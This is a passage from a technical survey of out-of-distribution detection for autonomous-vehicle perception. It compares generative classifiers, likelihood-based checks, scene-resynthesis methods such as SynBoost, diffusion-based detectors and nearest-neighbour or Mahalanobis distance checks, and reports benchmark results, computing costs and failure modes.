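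Pixel distance is also a crude measure of resemblance. If a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the side on a black background, 40 pixels change and the squared distance is 40. If the line disappears, only 20 pixels change. By this measure, an empty image resembles the original more than an image of the shifted line does.

A generative model can shift what it draws to match the input image, an advantage over a fixed set of stored images. For road images, it would also have to match the background. A normal truck in front of an unusual building could be far from every image the model can generate, while a pale trailer against a pale sky could be close to a generated image of empty sky.

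The mix of test images was also unrealistic. Three quarters of the characters were unfamiliar, but unusual objects are rare on roads, so false alarms matter much more there than in this experiment.

### Unfamiliar images can look more probable

Many generative models can also estimate how probable an image is. The obvious check is to reject images with a low probability density $p(x)$, or likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can go badly wrong. They trained Glow, a reversible network whose density can be calculated exactly, on one set of images and tested it on another. The scores below are in bits per pixel value, and a lower number means a higher density:

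| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Grey pictures of clothes | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model therefore gave house numbers a density around $2^{3300}$ times higher than the photographs it was trained to model, so a check that rejects low-density images would reject the photographs before the house numbers.

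Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in a VAE and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging five Glow models did not help. The effect did not occur in reverse, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

Their explanation is that the two sets have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around that average. If $p^*$ is the distribution of familiar images, $q$ that of unfamiliar ones and $x_0$ their shared average, the difference in log-density is approximately

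$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

Here $\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)$ is the curvature of the log-density at the average, and each $\Sigma$ describes how much one set of images varies. Near a peak the curvature is negative. If the unfamiliar images vary less, the difference between the two $\Sigma$ terms is also negative, so the result is positive and the unfamiliar images get the higher density. Summed over the pixels, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, the formula predicts the failure whatever values the network's parameters take. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but it passed a direct test in which reducing an image's contrast raised its likelihood.

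A point can have high probability density and still be unlike typical samples. For example, if 3,072 independent values each follow a standard normal distribution, their joint density is highest where all of them are zero, yet almost every sample lies about 55 units from that point. Similarly, a plain grey image can have a very high density under an image model even though the training data contained nothing like it.

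Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trace the problem to the simplicity of the images. When they replaced ever larger blocks of random noise with their average colour, the image became simpler and its likelihood rose. They also estimated each image's complexity from the size of its losslessly compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9, so the likelihood mostly measured how simple an image was.

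This weakness could affect detection of the overturned trailer. The trailer's roof is large, pale and smooth, so a check based on probability might rate it as more normal than a busy scene full of ordinary cars.

### Correcting for simple images and backgrounds

Serrà and colleagues subtract the complexity. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per pixel value, their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

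with the first term also in bits per pixel value. A higher score is more suspicious. A plain image needs few bits under the generative model, but it needs few bits in a compressed file as well, so its simplicity no longer makes it look familiar.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. In their test with clothes and digits, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. They train a second model on images in which they have replaced some of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%, at random. This destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics of the background. The score compares the original model $p_\theta$ with this background model $p_{\theta_0}$:

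$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels out and only the object remains. A low score suggests an unfamiliar image.

The table shows AUROC, for which random guessing gives 50%. Every row uses PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | After correction | Correction |
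|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Digits | 8.9% | 99.4% | Ren and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% | Ren and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 8.3% | 92.9% | Serrà and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Omniglot characters | 0.1% | 100% | Serrà and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 59.9% | 87.0% | Serrà and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 53.5% | Serrà and colleagues |
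| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 64.2% | 58.9% | Serrà and colleagues |

The corrections work best on images that are much simpler than the training photographs. They barely help or do harm on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are closer to the problem of a moose on a road because they contain ordinary photographs of many other kinds of objects. Glow did better on CIFAR-100, scoring 73.6% after correction. But it also scored 61.8% when the "unfamiliar" images were new CIFAR-10 photographs, which should give 50%, so part of its success may come from recognising its own training images.

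Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in DNA from unknown bacteria. Their correction raised AUROC only from 62.6% to 75.5%, and the bacteria that differed most from the known ones were generally the easiest to detect.

Both corrections depend on an assumption about unfamiliar images, because they in effect compare the model of familiar images with a stand-in for the unknown distribution of unfamiliar ones (*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, 2022). Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the stand-in. *Resultant* (2024) derives that a background model widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images only if it gives the unfamiliar ones a higher log-likelihood than the familiar ones. This condition holds for digits on a black background but may not hold for a moose in front of a forest, in which case the correction would narrow the gap.

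In practice, engineers first have to determine the background statistics of their data, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Ren and colleagues used other unfamiliar images, such as printed letters and greyed CIFAR-10 photographs, to choose the share of pixels to replace. For driving, the equivalent would be a collection of unusual objects that resembles the ones the car has yet to encounter.

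### Why even a perfect density model guarantees nothing

It is tempting to blame these failures on imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem would remain if the model knew the true density exactly, because density depends on how the data are encoded. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes the data, the new density is

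$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

The last factor accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. A bright pixel at 0.9 then has a density of 1.8, nine times that of a dark one at 0.1. If we store the cube of the brightness instead, we lose no information, but the density becomes $2/(3x)$, which is 0.74 for the bright pixel and 6.7 for the dark one. The dark pixel now has nine times the density of the bright one, although the scene is the same.

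Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, data can be re-encoded so that each point has any chosen positive density. They also prove that a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This defeats another popular remedy, which accepts only images whose log-density is close to the average for familiar images and so rejects even those that are too probable.

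Likelihood ratios do not depend on how the data are encoded, because changing the encoding multiplies both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels. But as Le Lan and Dinh note, a ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely encode images deliberately to confuse a check, but they point out that cameras and image processing re-encode scenes all the time, for instance by compressing the range of brightness or reducing the resolution. Their proof rules out a general guarantee, but a probability score can still give good results with a particular camera. An engineer who relies on such a score would therefore need to test it with the vehicle's own image processing, and probably again after changing the camera.

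### Distance is not probability

The check of Wang and colleagues measures how close the nearest generated image is to the image of the object, even if the model would rarely produce that generated image by chance. Because this distance does not depend on probability, the high density that Glow gives to house numbers is not direct evidence against the check. The check also works with an unmodified GAN, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their comparison because evaluating a GAN's likelihood is an open problem.

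Distance has similar weaknesses. Le Lan and Dinh remark that Euclidean distance rarely matches differences in meaning, and it also depends on how the image is encoded. Brightness values of 0.1 and 0.2 are as far apart as 0.8 and 0.9, but after cubing the values, the first gap is 0.007 and the second is 0.217. Many generators may also easily reproduce a smooth, pale surface. The trailer's roof could then pass a distance check for much the same reason it could pass a probability check.

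### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models have made generative classification feasible for detailed colour photographs. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, add random noise to an image and have the model predict that noise once for each possible class. The correct class should help the model most. If $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ the noisy image and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)$ the prediction for class $c$, the average error is

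$$e_c = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2\right]$$

where $t$ sets the amount of noise. The class with the smallest error wins. A model trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, reached 79.1% accuracy this way. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023), by Clark and Jaini, develops a similar method in parallel.

Good classification does not make the method a good check. If all classes are equally common, Li and colleagues turn the errors into class probabilities with

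$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-e_c}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j}}$$

A diffusion classifier also uses softmax to turn its errors into probabilities, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between the errors. Errors of 102 and 104 give the same probabilities as errors of 2 and 4, although the model fits the image far worse in the first case. A diffusion classifier can label a moose "pedestrian" with high confidence for the same reason that a discriminative network can.

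A check would need the absolute error, which is harder to measure. Li and colleagues found that the error varies widely with the particular noise used. They reduce the effect of this variation by using the same noise for every class and comparing only the differences in error, but the absolute error still includes it. The absolute error also approximates a bound on the log-likelihood, so the objections to probability scores may apply to it too.

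### Known objects in unfamiliar conditions

Generative classifiers have a more promising record when the objects are familiar but the conditions are not. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared them with discriminative networks on five such tests. A discriminative network can learn a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them, and then has little reason to learn what the bird looks like. A generative model has to account for the whole image. The table gives accuracy after the change in conditions or, where the test has groups, in the worst group:

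| Test | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, often on a misleading background | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair, with few blond men in training | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

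The generative classifier did best in each of these comparisons, though only the gains on birds and tissue samples are large. Its image model had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest discriminative network. Size alone does not seem to explain the result, because larger discriminative networks did no better on the bird test. On familiar comments, however, the generative classifier was 79.8% accurate, compared with 90.6% for a network trained the ordinary way.

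Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied a simple artificial problem to see when the generative method loses its advantage. Each example had one reliable feature, one misleading shortcut and many noisy features. The generative method ignored the shortcut when the reliable feature varied little within a class (a standard deviation of 0.15). When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the discriminative method did better on both familiar and shifted data.

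For driving, these tests are most relevant to ordinary errors, such as failing to recognize a bus because it is in an unusual place. Every test image belonged to a known class, so the results provide no evidence about objects outside those classes, such as a moose.

### Computing cost per image

The method of Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues took 18 seconds to classify one pet photograph on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet photograph. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 600 m in 18 seconds. The specification for the overturned trailer allows at most 2.0 seconds for everything before braking.

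A check could save time by testing only the label that the perception network chose. The pet test has 37 breeds. The software tried each breed 25 times, then tried the best five another 225 times each, for a total of 2,050 runs of the generative model at about 9 milliseconds per run. Testing one label 250 times would take about 2.2 seconds, which is too slow even for one object, and a car has to check many. Newer hardware would help, but 250 runs may also be too few to measure the absolute error reliably.

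Later work has reduced the computation needed without solving the problem. *Noise Matters* (2025) replaces random noise with noise optimised for classification. On ImageNet, this took about 24% of the time, including training, needed to average over five random noises, and accuracy was 3.19% higher. Still, in December 2025, Li, Kumar and Pathak called the computation needed to run generative classifiers "impractically high".

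Mao and colleagues review four ways to speed up diffusion models: training a smaller or faster model to imitate a slow one, training a model to jump straight to the final image, taking fewer and better-chosen steps, and reducing the computation in each step. Some models now generate an image in one or a few steps. These gains may carry over only partly to a check, which repeats its measurement to average out noise rather than to improve an image. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) explores another type of model.

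A VAE needs far less computation. The encoder maps the input to a latent vector and the decoder generates an image from it, so checking one label takes a single pass through each. It is not yet known whether such a quick reconstruction is accurate enough to keep false alarms low on real roads.

### Training a monitor to compare the two images

*TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* (2024) describes a system that learns how to compare an input with its reconstruction, instead of relying on pixel distance. The existing classifier serves as the encoder, and a generator redraws the image from the classifier's internal features and predicted class. A third network, the monitor, receives the original image, the features and the redrawn image, then accepts or rejects the classifier's output. The monitor judges whether the classifier is right, which is the target that Guérin and colleagues recommend.

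The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, not road scenes. The researchers tested the monitor on images from other datasets, altered photographs, deliberate attacks and ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs that the classifier got wrong. The monitor reached an AUROC of 99.46%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified images, it accepted 3.42% of the others. The classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs were the hardest to detect.

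The generator contributed little to this result. Removing the original image from the monitor's inputs reduced accuracy by about 25%, while adding both the features and the redrawn image raised it by only about 4%. The researchers also tried a diffusion model as the generator but found it slow.

The monitor learned from examples of the kinds of failure it had to detect, so its scores are a weaker guide to new kinds of failure. In *TRYGEN*, the outliers came from existing datasets and altered photographs, and a moose on a motorway may not resemble any of them. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) instead uses a generator to make artificial outliers for training the classifier itself.

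## Redrawing the scene from the network's labels and looking for differences

The second generative design checks a whole scene at once. A generator draws a picture from a segmentation network's pixel labels alone, and a comparison network marks where the picture differs from the photograph.

Suppose a sofa has fallen off a van and the segmentation network labels its pixels "road". The generator, working from those labels, draws asphalt where the photograph shows a sofa. The comparison network gives the mismatched pixels a high suspicion score, and the check rejects the label.

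*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for this task, defines the method compactly. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label map for a photograph $x$, $g$ the generator and $d$ the comparison network, the suspicion scores for all pixels are

$$s(x) = d\big(\hat{y}(x),\; g(\hat{y}(x)),\; x\big)$$

The generator receives only $\hat{y}(x)$, not the photograph. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the photograph itself, so it may reproduce the sofa along with everything else.

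### The 2019 method

Lis, Nakka and colleagues introduced this approach in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), after finding that autoencoders tended to output a lower-quality copy of any input. They trained two existing segmentation networks on BDD100K. To redraw the scenes, they used pix2pixHD, a GAN that turns label maps into pictures, which they trained on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes.

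The label "car" does not specify a colour, so a red car may be redrawn in blue. Subtracting one picture from the other would therefore not work, and the comparison network has to learn which differences matter. It extracts features from both pictures with VGG, a network already trained on ordinary photographs, and measures how well the features correlate at several scales. A smaller network processes the labels, and a decoder combines everything into a score for each pixel.

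Training the comparison network required no unusual objects. The researchers took correct label maps from Cityscapes and gave randomly chosen objects a wrong class. If they changed a car to "vegetation", the generator drew a bush, and the comparison network learned to mark the pixels where the photograph showed a car.

They tested the method on Lost and Found, which shows small items such as cargo and toys left on streets, and on 60 web photographs of animals, rocks and other objects on or near roads. It beat the methods based on uncertainty and on autoencoders on both. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) lists its AUROC as 82% on Lost and Found, or 93% when only the road area is scored, and 83% on the web photographs.

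These figures make the method look better than it is, because unusual objects cover a tiny share of the pixels. Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt the method with better segmentation and drawing networks, which raised AUROC on Lost and Found to 93%. On a benchmark of 275 photographs from the same source, the rebuilt version had an AP of only 5.7%.

### What SynthCP and SynBoost added

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, replaced the trained comparison with a simple formula. Their method, SynthCP, runs the segmentation network on both pictures and takes the feature vectors $\mathbf{f}_i$ from its last layer at each pixel $i$. With $\hat{x}$ as the drawing, the suspicion score is

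$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{f}_i(x)\cdot\mathbf{f}_i(\hat{x})}{\|\mathbf{f}_i(x)\|\,\|\mathbf{f}_i(\hat{x})\|}$$

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. On StreetHazards, a simulated set with 250 types of unusual object, the area under the precision-recall curve was 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for softmax confidence.

That result depends on a correction that weakens the check on confident errors, where such checks matter most. Imperfect drawings caused many false alarms, so Xia and colleagues replaced the score with $1-p$ wherever the softmax confidence $p$ exceeded 0.999. This cut FPR95, here the share of normal pixels flagged, from 46.0% to 28.4%. But a sofa labelled "road" with a confidence of 0.9995 gets a suspicion score of 0.0005, however little the drawing resembles the sofa.

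SynthCP also has a version that uses a trained comparison network to find ordinary errors on known classes. The drawing improved detection of wrong pixels only slightly. With one segmentation network, this version reached an AP of 55.5%, compared with 52.2% for a similar network that received the photograph and labels but no drawing. With another segmentation network, the figures were 50.0% and 48.8%.

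Di Biase and colleagues based their method, SynBoost, on three ways a network can mislabel an unusual object. The network may give the object one wrong class, such as "person" for a bird. It may blend the object into the background, as when it labels boxes "road". Or it may split the object into several classes, as when it labels a dog part person, part vegetation and part terrain. Redrawing worked poorly for split objects, because the generator cannot make a sensible picture from a patchwork of labels.

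SynBoost therefore adds maps of the segmentation network's uncertainty. One is the entropy at each pixel,

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the softmax probability of class $c$. If two classes have 50% each, $H$ is 1 bit. If one has 99% and another 1%, it is 0.08. A second map uses the gap between the top two probabilities, and a third measures how much the features of the photograph and drawing differ. The comparison network uses all three, and SynBoost then averages its output with the maps.

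The researchers also changed the training. Cityscapes marks objects outside its classes as "void", and they used these as examples of unusual objects, giving up the advantage of training without any. The table shows what each addition contributed on validation images from Lost and Found, averaged over five training runs:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 method, rebuilt | 6% | 48% |
| SynBoost without void examples or uncertainty maps | 15% | 63% |
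| SynBoost without uncertainty maps | 39% | 64% |
| SynBoost without the final averaging | 58% | 66% |
| Full SynBoost | 55% | 40% |

On the benchmark's 275 test photographs, AP rose from 5.7% to 43.2%. Much of this gain came from the void examples and the uncertainty maps rather than from better drawings. The two softmax maps have low values when the network is confident, so SynBoost still has to rely mainly on the difference between the original and redrawn pictures to catch a confident misclassification.

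### Erasing a patch of road and filling it in

A narrower variant leaves out the label-to-picture generator. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) start with the area that a segmentation network labels as road or sidewalk. They erase the part of this area inside a square of 200 × 200 pixels, and a general-purpose network fills the gap to match its surroundings. The square then moves in steps that overlap by 70%, and the software averages the overlapping results. This removes a sofa inside the square but keeps the texture of the actual road.

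The comparison network was trained on Cityscapes photographs with people, vehicles and traffic signs pasted onto the road. On a new set of photographs with varied road surfaces, the method had an average precision of 84.7%, compared with 34.5% for the 2019 method. In snowfall, the new method had 55.3% and the 2019 method had 19.2%.

Lis and colleagues then retrained the comparison network with different pictures in place of the filled-in road. The results, in AP on road pixels, are awkward for redrawing:

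| Second picture given to the comparison network | Varied roads, daylight | Lost and Found, validation | Lost and Found, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road erased and filled in | 84.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| A copy of the photograph | 81.9% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Scene redrawn from labels | 69.9% | 75.6% | 68.2% |

Filling in the road scored only two to three points higher than giving the comparison network the same photograph twice, and redrawing the scene from labels did worse than using no second picture. The comparison network had evidently learned to detect most obstacles directly. It was still essential, because simply subtracting the filled-in picture from the photograph gave an AP of 15.3% on the varied roads.

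The method can also miss obstacles because it searches only the area predicted to be road. To detect 95% of obstacle pixels on the Lost and Found test set, it had to flag 99.1% of normal pixels as well, compared with 1.0% when given the true outline of the road. Lis and colleagues reply that a car will not drive outside the area it has recognised as road, but this is true only if the planner treats everything else as undrivable.

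Large obstacles are a different problem because, as Lis and colleagues note, the filling network can re-create an object that is only partly inside the erased square. A 13.6 m trailer lying across the road at 112 m is about 267 pixels wide in the image from a camera with a focal length of 2,200 pixels. No 200-pixel square would cover it, so the network might fill the gap with more of the trailer.

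### How redrawing fails

Poor drawings of normal scenes cause false alarms. The 2019 method flagged an unusual fence and a dark sky that were correctly labelled but looked unlike the training pictures. Many such alarms probably lie away from the road. On the Lost and Found test photographs, the original method had an AP of 67.0% when only road pixels counted, and the rebuilt version had 5.7% on whole images, though the two implementations differ. An engineer can look for these false alarms by running the check on ordinary drives and sorting the alarms by class, weather and road surface.

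The opposite failure occurs when a wrong label produces a plausible drawing. Lis and colleagues show examples in which their 2019 method missed animals labelled "person" and a load of hay labelled "vegetation". People and plants vary so much in appearance that the comparison network has to tolerate large differences between photograph and drawing. In a test, the misses would be concentrated in a few labels, which an overall AP would not reveal.

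The animals are a serious example because labelling a moose "pedestrian" is the same kind of error. Lis and colleagues point out that the vehicle's label map still contains an obstacle, but the planner may wrongly predict how that obstacle will move.

A comparison network can also share the segmentation network's blind spots. SynthCP is the clearest case because it compares features from the segmentation network itself. If that network maps a moose and the person drawn in its place to vectors 10° apart, the suspicion score is only 0.015. Separately trained comparison networks can be overconfident too. SynBoost's FPR95 was 66% before the final averaging and 40% after it, and Di Biase and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence. When they learned the averaging weights in training instead of searching for them, FPR95 rose from 39.6% to 58.6%. Counting misses separately for objects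 that the segmentation network labels with high confidence can expose shared blind spots.

Small, distant objects can disappear at the resolution used for comparison. SynBoost segments a frame at 2,048 × 1,024 pixels but compares images at 512 × 256. With the same focal length as before, a box 30 cm high at 112 m is six pixels high in the full frame and one or two in the comparison. The overturned trailer, about 2.5 m high, would still be 12 pixels high in the comparison. A test therefore needs to report misses by distance and size.

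### Running time and what the design needs

The full version of SynBoost takes 1.5 seconds per frame on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, most of the 2.0 seconds that the trailer specification allows at 120 km/h. A lighter version is much faster but less accurate:

| Step | Full version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel | 1,256 ms | 47 ms |
| Drawing the scene | 192 ms | 62 ms |
| Measuring feature differences | 13 ms | 13 ms |
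| Comparing the pictures | 53 ms | 53 ms |
| Total | 1,514 ms | 175 ms |
| AP on Lost and Found validation images | 55.1% | 36.0% |

If the vehicle already runs the segmentation network, the check adds only 258 ms or 128 ms. Newer hardware would reduce both figures.

Redrawing would require a vehicle that uses only a box detector to also have a segmentation network, and people would have to label training images pixel by pixel. Matching individual objects against generated or stored examples requires neither. Redrawing also needs a generator trained for the whole operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The trailer specification covers motorways by day and night, so a generator trained on city streets would probably draw many normal scenes badly. Each extension of the ODD, such as to snow or tunnels, would require new pictures and new tests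 for false alarms.

### Diffusion models and the move from pixels to features

Diffusion models can redraw a scene without labels. Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, train one on normal off-road scenes, then have it edit each new photograph. The edited picture $x'$ comes from the distribution

$$q(x' \mid x) \propto q(x')\, e^{-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2}$$

The first factor favours pictures that are probable among normal scenes, the second favours pictures close to the photograph $x$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Ideally, the model replaces a vehicle with soil and leaves the vegetation unchanged. Because the first factor is a probability density, the problem with smooth, simple images may also occur here.

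The diffusion model also makes slight changes everywhere, so the results depend heavily on how the original and redrawn images are compared. On RUGD, a set of photographs taken by off-road robots, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.302 when the researchers compared colours and 0.709 when they compared features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A simple search for the nearest stored feature reached 0.705 without redrawing the image. The gap was larger on a second set, RELLIS, where redrawing scored 0.568 and the search scored 0.536. Editing took about 18 seconds per image, or 1.8 seconds with faster sampling.

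Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, avoid drawing pictures. They add noise $\epsilon$ to the segmentation network's features, and a diffusion model trained on normal features predicts that noise as $\epsilon_\theta$. The score is

$$s = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta \cdot \epsilon}{\|\epsilon_\theta\|\,\|\epsilon\|}$$

The score is close to −1 if the prediction points in the right direction, and higher for unfamiliar features. On the 60 web photographs from 2019, it had an AP of 86.7% with a small amount of noise. Reconstructing the features and measuring the error gave an AP of 52.5% with the same amount of noise and 84.6% with the best amount, and larger amounts require more runs of the model.

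Galesso and colleagues also found that when a diffusion model processed neighbouring features together, it often reconstructed the inside of unusual objects correctly from their surroundings and so gave them low anomaly scores. Processing each feature separately raised AP from 67.3% to 84.7%. The method still does poorly on small obstacles because its feature maps are coarse.

Redrawing whole pictures no longer looks competitive as a check while the vehicle drives. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the 2019 method and SynBoost as effective but computationally demanding and less suitable for real-time use. *UMAD* (2024) reconstructs scenes with a world model, a network that learns how driving scenes develop. It reports a 36.9% reduction in FPR95 on the simulated dataset AnoVox, but reconstruction quality varied, which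 affected detection. The paper leaves real driving for later work.

Reconstructing features has worked better. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on AnoVox, mainly ones that compare features, because on-board computers have limited capacity. One of the most accurate, Dinomaly, learns to reconstruct a pretrained network's features on normal scenes and flags places where the reconstruction is poor. It took 45 ms per image on an Intel i5 system, and a smaller version took 19 ms. Both had a pixel-level AP of 66%. The scenes were simulated, so false alarms could be more common on real roads.

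Generators that draw from label maps are also used to make training images. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one to produce street scenes in different weather, adds unusual objects with a second model, and trains detectors on the 10,230 resulting images. Average AP rose by 3.25% across four detectors. None of these detectors redraws the scene while driving.

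## Comparing the object with the nearest stored examples

A check that needs no generator can store known examples, measure how far a new object is from the closest ones, and reject the network's label if the distance is too large. On one set of off-road photographs, Jiang and colleagues found that a search like this detected unusual objects almost as well as redrawing the scene with a diffusion model.

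### Turning an image region into a feature vector

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The numbers a chosen layer produces for one region of the image are that region's feature vector. A box detector can supply one vector per box. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, cuts the image into small square patches and supplies one vector per patch.

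Regions in which the network detects similar features have similar vectors, even if an object has moved by a pixel, so distances between vectors usually match visual resemblance better than distances between pixel values do.

A developer builds the check in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the feature extractor, the part of a network that produces the vectors, and keep the vectors of known objects.
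2. If the store is too large, replace the vectors with a summary, such as one average per class.
3. Measure the distances of other known objects and choose a threshold, for instance one that accepts 95% of them.
4. While the vehicle drives, compute each new object's vector and reject the label if the distance exceeds the threshold.

None of these steps needs examples of unusual objects.

### Three ways to measure the distance

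The k-nearest-neighbour method uses the stored vectors directly. If $z$ is the new object's vector and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest vector in the store, the distance is

$$d_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every vector to length one before comparison, so that only its direction matters. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) apply the method to driving scenes, using the average distance to the three closest of 100,000 stored vectors.

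The prototype method replaces the store with a few representative vectors per class. If $p_{c,j}$ is representative $j$ of class $c$, the distance is

$$d(z) = \min_{c,j} \|z - p_{c,j}\|$$

With one representative per class, this is usually the class average $\mu_c$.

The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how much a class normally varies in each direction, which the covariance matrix $S_c$ describes:

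$$d_c(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top S_c^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}$$

A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the class hardly varies.

Suppose a network uses two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The store holds four traffic signs, at (3, 1), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 2), and four trucks, at (1, 3), (2, 3), (1, 5) and (2, 5). The network's raw score is $x_1$ for "traffic sign" and $x_2$ for "truck". It now encounters an ordinary sign at (6, 2) and an overturned trailer at (4, −2):

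| | Ordinary sign | Overturned trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "traffic sign" | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Distance to the nearest stored sign | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Distance to the third-nearest stored sign | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Distance to the average sign | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the signs | 2.2 | 7.0 |

The network is more confident about the trailer than about the real sign, but every distance is larger for the trailer. The Mahalanobis distance separates them best because the stored signs vary little in $x_2$, the direction in which the trailer is unusual.

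The Mahalanobis check works less well when a class does not form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Sun and colleagues tested their feature vectors statistically and found that the classes did not follow the normal distribution the check assumes. They then compared checks on one CIFAR-10 network, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, the softmax check wrongly accepted 58% of images, the Mahalanobis check 38% and the nearest-neighbour check 29%. The Mahalanobis figure ranged from 6% on one dataset to 84% on another.

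### Fewer errors, but fewer labelled pixels

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested the Mahalanobis distance on three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. They described each class by the mean and covariance of up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. The check rejected a pixel if it was too far from the class the network had chosen.

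They set a hypothetical requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% of the pixels still labelled. Risk here means one minus the IoU, which is the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either covers. The best network on unfamiliar datasets, a DeepLab model, gave these results:

| Test images | Risk without the check | Pixels still labelled at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
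| Cityscapes, new German cities | 19% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 25% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 31% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.1% |

When conditions are close to those in training, the check lowers risk while rejecting few objects, but it is useless in very different conditions. On BDD100K, it would have to reject almost every object to reach 15% risk. Some of this difference in performance comes from different cameras and labelling rules rather than from the roads.

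On several datasets, a stricter threshold raised the risk of one network, PSPNet, because the check rejected correctly labelled pixels faster than wrongly labelled ones. The results are somewhat optimistic, since Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold over each image's own range of distances, which they call infeasible in a moving vehicle.

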